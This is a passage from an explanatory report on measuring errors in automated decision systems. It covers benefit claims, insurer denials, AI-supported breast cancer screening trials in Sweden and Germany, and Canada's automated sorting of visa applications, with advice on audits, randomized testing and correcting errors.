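Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received in 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether an insurer that reports 0% had no appeals or rejected them all. They also can't calculate a lower limit like the 9.3% above. Counts do exist for marketplace insurers. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that these insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims for care already given in 2024, and that patients appealed 262,982 of them, or 0.3%. The insurers upheld about two-thirds of the appealed denials, so successful appeals corrected about one denial in 1,000.

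False approvals almost never produce appeals, because the applicant got what they asked for. Suppose that 3,000 of the agency's 4,500 unescalated errors are false approvals and 1,500 are false denials. If one in ten wrongly refused households appeals and wins, appeals uncover 150 errors, about 3% of the total, and all of them are false denials. If the agency adjusted its software based on those appeals, it would make the software more lenient, even though two-thirds of the errors are false approvals.

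Appeals are still worth studying for leads. Hearing officers can record the cause of each reversal, and 20 reversals for misreading the same document are reason to search immediately for other cases with that error.

### Known answers, later outcomes and complaints

The agency can also test the whole system with invented claims whose correct answers it knows. It could submit 200 every night, including our warehouse household, the fisherman, and some claims that the system should escalate. A test claim from a provider with two taxpayer numbers would have exposed the health insurer's broken routing on the first night. These tests quickly detect known types of fault, but passing them all doesn't show that the system is free of types nobody has thought of. The agency also can't use them to estimate an error rate, because it chose the claims itself.

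Later events reveal some errors that the case file doesn't show. A lender learns which borrowers default, and a screening programme learns which cleared patients develop cancer before their next scan. Benefit agencies can compare the income in each approved claim with the wages that employers report months later. Such checks can cover every approved case cheaply, and they are among the few that catch false approvals. But they are slow, and a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. A sound loan can default, and a household's income can rise after a correct approval. Michigan's MiDAS system treated wage mismatches as proof of fraud, although they justified only a review of the case.

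Complaints become informative when they cluster. Suppose the agency gets 200 complaints a month about decisions for workers at 100 similar-sized employers, an average of two each. If one employer's workers send nine in a month, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a group that large somewhere among the 100 employers only about once every three and a half years. Perhaps the employer has changed the layout of its pay slips and the software now reads overtime as regular pay. If one in ten affected households complains, nine complaints mean about 90 errors.

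Errors affecting groups that rarely complain need a different check. Odu suggests using software to scan every claim for procedures that an insurer denies much more often in particular ZIP codes or for particular groups of people. The scan doesn't depend on anyone knowing how to object. A higher denial rate can have a legitimate cause, so someone still has to review a sample of those denials.

### Checks after each software change

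Software faults often begin when someone changes a system or forgets to update it. One insurer denied a 74-year-old cancer patient's radiation therapy because its system misread the dates it had authorised. The HHS Office of Inspector General pointed out that system errors like this can do more harm than a reviewer's mistake because they recur until the insurer notices. It recommended that insurers take extra steps to ensure that changes affecting coverage or payment, such as a renewed provider contract, are coded correctly.

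Before a new version goes live, the agency can run both it and the old version on 20,000 recent claims and list every claim on which they differ. Suppose they differ on 240 claims, 200 of which change from approval to refusal. Reviewers then examine 100 of those 200 and all of the other 40. The list should include claims that the old version escalated but the new one decides alone, because the new version could be overconfident on these.

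When the law changes, the agency should first work out how many decisions should change. If a lower income limit should affect about 300 of the 20,000 claims and the new version changes none, nobody has loaded the new limit. If it changes 2,000, something else has gone wrong. Comparing versions can't expose an error that both contain, so the agency also needs the known-answer claims and, in the first week after release, an extra random sample of live decisions.

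### Tracing one error to all the others

Correcting the claim in which someone found an error is only the start, because software that got one claim wrong has probably got similar ones wrong for the same reason. Suppose that four of the eight errors in one month's random sample are refusals of households with overtime. The agency could proceed like this:

1. Escalate all new claims with overtime until programmers have corrected the fault.
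2. Rebuild one wrong decision from the stored documents, rules and settings, then change one thing at a time until the answer changes. This identifies the cause.
3. List every claim that the cause could have affected, whatever its outcome and whoever decided it.
4. Decide those claims again with the corrected rule, and have caseworkers check a sample of the ones that change and a sample of the ones that don't.
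5. Sample claims just outside the list, to see whether the fault reaches further.
6. Pay what the agency owes, cancel any debts and penalties that followed from the error, and reopen appeal deadlines that have passed.
7. Add the original claim to the nightly tests, and find out which earlier check should have caught the fault.

Suppose the faulty rule took effect in March, and the search in step 3 lists 20,000 claims with overtime since then. The second run changes 1,500 refusals to approvals. At $900 each, the agency owes these households $1.35 million. If it had waited for appeals, perhaps 150 of the households would have got their money. Caseworkers then check 300 of the 18,500 unchanged claims and find no errors, so by the rule of three, the unchanged claims probably contain at most about 185 errors.

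The list in step 3 is the easiest part to get wrong. If staff search only refusals, they will miss households that the software approved for too little. If they search only automated decisions, they will miss claims where caseworkers followed the same incorrect instruction. If they search only the overtime field in the database, they will miss every pay slip whose overtime a clerk typed in as regular pay, so they need to search the stored documents as well.

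Step 5 tests the diagnosis. If caseworkers review 300 claims with bonuses but no overtime and find that 12 were wrongly decided, the faulty rule evidently applies to other irregular pay too, and the agency has to widen the search and repeat the later steps. An agency that bought the software should also tell the vendor, because other states may be refusing the same kinds of household.

In step 6, the agency should pay people without asking them to apply again, because those who didn't appeal may not answer a letter now. It should also count payments that arrive rather than letters sent, because a repayment can go to an old address, as Michigan's fraud notices did. If 1,500 payments go out and 240 come back, the agency still has to find 240 households.

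## Testing the whole arrangement in service

An office can test its software, its caseworkers and its audits separately and still end up with a poor system, because each part changes the conditions in which the others work.

In the first escalation example, the SNAP office expected 540 wrong decisions a month. Suppose sound tests of the software and of the caseworkers produced that figure, and that two things change after launch. Caseworkers now see only difficult claims, and their accuracy on them falls from 85% to 80%. And 200 households a month with incomes over the limit learn that leaving out a second pay slip brings a quick approval. Their claims used to go to caseworkers, but now the software approves them.

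| | Expected from separate tests | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Software's decisions | 8,000, of which 240 wrong | 8,200, of which 440 wrong |
| Caseworkers' decisions | 2,000, of which 300 wrong | 1,800, of which 360 wrong |
| Total wrong | 540 | 800 |

Caseworkers alone would also have made 800 errors, so the arrangement no longer reduces errors. Managers may still think it is improving, because coverage has risen from 80% to 82%.

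Something similar happened in breast cancer screening. An older kind of software marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays), but it increased false alarms and their costs. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that its use in screening could not be justified.

### Stages of a test

A benefit office could test the whole arrangement in four stages:

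1. Silent running: the software scores every live claim, but caseworkers decide as before and never see its answers.
2. Limited launch: one office uses the software for one type of claim, and a caseworker checks each automated decision before it takes effect.
3. Random assignment: a computer assigns each new claim by chance either to the new arrangement or to caseworkers alone.
4. Continued measurement: after the full launch, a small random share of claims still goes to caseworkers alone.

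Silent running shows how many claims the software would escalate and which documents it can't read. It can't show how caseworkers respond to the software's proposals, because they don't see them. The limited launch is meant to catch practical faults, such as refusal letters that leave out the right to appeal.

Only random assignment of claims gives a fair estimate of the arrangement's effect. If caseworkers alone get 8% of claims wrong and the arrangement gets 5.4% wrong, reviewers need to check about 1,450 claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $12 a review, that costs about $35,000.

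If the law requires a person to make every refusal, caseworkers must make the refusals in both groups of a randomized trial, and the agency can vary only the rest of the process. Where the agency can't lawfully assign individual claims at random, it may be able to launch the software in one office after another in random order. It can then compare the offices that have switched with those still waiting, though this needs more claims than assigning them individually because offices differ.

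From the limited launch onwards, the office needs *stopping rules*, written in advance, that set out which results end the test and what happens next. For example, all claims could return to caseworkers if the monthly audit finds too many errors, if escalated claims wait more than 20 days on average, or if the software issues a single refusal that the law reserves for a person. The office must keep enough trained caseworkers to take the claims back.

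The office should also decide in advance when it will compare the two groups. If it tests for a difference ten times and stops at the first result that meets the usual 5% standard, it has about a 19% chance of wrongly finding a difference when the groups are equally accurate.

In the last stage, caseworkers still decide 2% of claims on their own, or 200 a month. Each of these costs $30 instead of the arrangement's average of $7, which adds $4,600 a month. If errors later rise both in these claims and in the rest, the likely cause is a change in the claims or the rules. If errors rise only in the rest, the office should suspect the new arrangement.

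### The Swedish screening trial

Breast cancer screening has had this kind of test, which few administrative systems have. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each examination and can recall a woman for further tests. Many countries are short of radiologists, so a safe way to use fewer readings would be valuable.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, it worked like this:

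1. After the images were taken, software called Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. If the score was 1 to 9, one radiologist read the examination. If it was 10, two did.
3. The radiologists saw the score and read the images. For scores of 8 to 10, they then turned on marks that highlighted suspicious spots.
4. They cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

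In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's examinations they would read, so those who were enthusiastic about AI could not choose to work with it.

When the software failed on 342 examinations, radiologists read them in the usual way, and the researchers still counted those women in the AI group. A benefit office running a similar test should count claims its software can't process in the software group, because those failures are part of the arrangement being tested.

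Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported all of these results except the last row, which comes from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| | AI group | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
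| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The number of readings fell by 44%, but the researchers did not measure the hours saved. Screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms.

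The score directed the second radiologist to the right examinations. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, Lång and colleagues found this pattern:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 |

The software cleared nobody by itself, so in this report's terms its coverage was zero, and escalation meant adding a second person. The trial is strong evidence for using a score to allocate staff, but it didn't test letting software decide alone.

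The trial would continue only if, after 80,000 women had joined, the AI group's detection rate was above three cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, so the trial continued. That limit was rather low, since the AI group could have found a third fewer cancers than the comparison group, whose rate was 5.1, and still passed. The clinic also watched for a fall in the overall recall rate, which could have given an earlier warning of missed cancers. A benefit office, which gets results sooner, could set a stricter limit and check it within weeks.

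The results also depended on the radiologists. They were told to recall women the software placed in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 39% of that group. Hernström and colleagues mention two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, that combined AI with radiologists in other ways and found only 4–5% more cancers. Those studies also used different software, so the workflow may not explain the whole difference in detection.

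### Cancers that appear between screenings

The score table counts only cancers that somebody found. When a radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, her screening records look the same as a healthy woman's. The cancer may later cause a lump and be diagnosed at a hospital before her next mammogram, which doctors call an *interval cancer*. A regional cancer registry records it whatever the software and the radiologist concluded, so a count of interval cancers can reveal errors that the screening programme missed.

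Not every interval cancer is a screening error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even knowing what to look for, radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 31% of cases. The other cancers may have been invisible or may have grown later. Interval cancers are still a useful measure when women are randomly assigned, because cancers that no radiologist could have seen should be about equally common in both groups.

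The rates in MASAI correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. Chance alone typically changes such a difference by about 13, so a gap of 11 does not prove a real reduction. The cancer news service ecancer nevertheless reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, although the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

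The trial did establish *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, and the worst plausible result was an 18% increase in interval cancers. A result within that margin could still include a much larger percentage rise in cancers that were visible at screening but missed. If the Swiss share applied in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers were visible at screening. An 18% increase would mean 17 more interval cancers, and if all of these were visible too, visible misses would have risen by almost 60%. The extra cancers found at screening make this unlikely, but an office should do this calculation before choosing a margin for its own trial.

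*Sensitivity*, the share of known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). Most of this improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found with AI, and less from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If 11 of those 76 would otherwise have become interval cancers, some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early cancers most likely to be harmless, which is reassuring, but later screening rounds will be more informative.

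The trial used one reading centre, one brand of mammography machine and one version of the software, and most of its radiologists were highly experienced. Newer versions of the software may behave differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, reports that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. For interval cancers, which had not been found at screening, the share was about 45% with both versions. A benefit office that tested updates only on errors it already knew about could overlook the same lack of improvement on errors it had missed.

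### Germany's safeguard and its missing random assignment

A larger German study, PRAIM, used AI to check radiologists' decisions after they had made them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose whether to use viewing software with AI.

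The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also had a *safety net* for the most suspicious ones. The radiologist first read these examinations without help. If they marked one as normal, the software showed an alert with the suspicious spot and a prompt to reconsider.

Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right. Radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

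A benefit office could adopt the safety net. The software would raise an alert only after a caseworker had decided to refuse a claim, and only if it was highly confident that the household qualified. The caseworker could not copy the software's answer, because they would already have decided before seeing it.

PRAIM's weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Suppose the AI makes no difference, and that 10,000 examinations tagged as normal contain no cancers while 10,000 others contain 120. Suppose also that radiologists use the AI software for 8,000 of the examinations tagged as normal and 4,000 of the others.

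| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 8,000 (no cancers) | 2,000 (no cancers) |
| Not tagged normal | 4,000 (48 cancers) | 6,000 (72 cancers) |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 4 | 9 |

AI appears to halve the detection rate, although radiologists find 12 cancers per 1,000 untagged examinations with or without it. The researchers discovered this habit during the study and had to change their planned analysis to give more weight to comparisons between similar examinations read by the same radiologists.

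| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers found and slightly fewer recalls. These figures may well be right, since several alternative analyses gave similar results. But before adjustment, the AI group had 16% more recalls, so the favourable recall result depends on the statistical method. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning participants at random.

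Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if no radiologist read the examinations tagged as normal. Readings would fall by 57%, and detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. Radiologists did read those examinations in the study, so both figures are estimates. PRAIM's interval cancers were not yet known, so the study can't show how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed.

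### Canada's sorting of visitor visas

Canada's visa system has handled far more cases than a trial would, but the government has published much less about the results. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018. It extended this to all other countries in January 2022, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026).

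An applicant for a temporary resident visa must be both eligible for the visa and admissible to Canada. For routine applications, the software can find the applicant eligible without an officer's review. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of certain people whom Canada had approved for a visit in the previous ten years. An officer still assesses admissibility, including security and criminal checks, and makes the final decision. Applications that the software doesn't find eligible go to an officer for a full review. Only officers can refuse an application, and the software never recommends a refusal.

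Many health insurers use the same approve-only design, which raises the question of whether the software's sorting influences the people who decide the remaining cases. The immigration law blog Meurrens on Immigration suggests that officers might be swayed if they know how the software sorted an application. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, but its briefing note doesn't say whether the training works.

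The department has published an impact assessment for the visa software and a review by the National Research Council. The review dates from 2018, before the worldwide extension, and IRCC acknowledges on its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page that the review doesn't cover everything in the government's 2019 directive on automated decisions. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, lawyers, policy experts, officers and data analysts review the rules its tools use. Staff also routinely check that the results are consistent with those of a full human review.

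That last check measures agreement with officers, so it can't detect an error that officers make too. Neither the briefing note nor the public explanation gives figures for:

- the share of visitor visa applications that receive an automatic finding
- how often officers later overturn one
- how many automatic findings were wrong
- whether similar applications fare differently when the software sends them to full review
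- what happened after the visitors arrived

IRCC reasonably keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, but it could publish most of these figures without revealing any rules. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examines accountability in this system. New Canadian Media's report on the research, *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, describes sorting that shapes outcomes before an officer signs a refusal, in ways that almost nobody outside the department can see.

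IRCC could fill some of these gaps with two random tests. It could send a random 2% of routine applications to officers for full review, without telling them which ones, and count how many they found ineligible. It could also hide the software's sorting from officers on a random half of the other applications. If officers refused a smaller share of that half, it would mean that seeing the sorting makes them more likely to refuse.

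IRCC could find some false approvals by checking later outcomes, such as whether visitors left on time. Refused applicants never make the trip, so to find false refusals IRCC would need independent reviewers to re-examine a sample of refused applications.

### What a benefit office or insurer would have to measure

To reach the standard of the Swedish trial, an organisation needs a random comparison group and a measure for each of its main results:

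| | Swedish trial | Benefit office | Health insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Two radiologists | Caseworkers alone | Clinicians alone |
| Work | Readings, including consensus meetings | Staff hours, including appeals and corrections | Clinicians' hours, including appeals |
| Correct findings | Cancers found | Eligible households approved | Necessary treatments approved |
| False alarms or approvals | Healthy women recalled | Ineligible households approved | Unnecessary treatments approved |
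| Possible missed cases | Interval cancers | Refused households with incomes under the limit | Refused patients who later need emergency care |
| Where missed cases appear | Cancer registry | Tax records | Hospital records |

The office and the insurer should also measure waiting times, and report every result separately for groups the software might treat differently.

The last two rows are the hardest. The record has to come from outside the system, because software that misreads a pay slip will store the wrong income, and its refusal will look correct in the office's database. Appeals don't meet this standard either, because they cover only the people who complain. Tax records come from employers and cover refused households as well as approved ones.

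Suppose each group in the trial has 20,000 claims. Six months later, the office matches all the refused households to tax records. It finds that 330 refused households in the caseworkers' group had incomes under the limit in the month of the claim, compared with 260 in the group with the new arrangement. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 24, so a difference of 70 is good evidence that the groups really differ.

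Some of these refusals, like some interval cancers, are not errors, because the households were ineligible for other reasons, such as missing a required interview. Random assignment gave both groups similar numbers of such applicants. But one group may have been better at identifying them, so reviewers should examine a sample of the refusals from each. The office should use the tax records only to compare the groups and choose files for review, not as proof against individuals.

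Even this test would miss the error in our warehouse household's case. The household's income was over the limit with the overtime included, so the tax record would appear to confirm the refusal. Outside records can reveal that the office misread a fact, but not that it misread a rule. To find misread rules, the office needs reviewers who don't rely on its manuals, such as hearing officers, to decide a random sample of refusals from both groups.

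An insurer has a harder task. Emergency admissions are rare and have many causes, so it would need a large trial. Patients who are refused coverage may also pay for the treatment themselves. The insurer could ask independent clinicians to follow up a random sample of refused patients from both groups and find out whether they received the care, who paid and what happened to them.

Some outcomes take years to measure. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026, when a newer version of its software was already available. The researchers are storing the mammograms so that they can run new versions on them and compare the scores with what later happened to the women. A benefit office can store its trial claims for the same purpose, and it should get its first outcomes within months.
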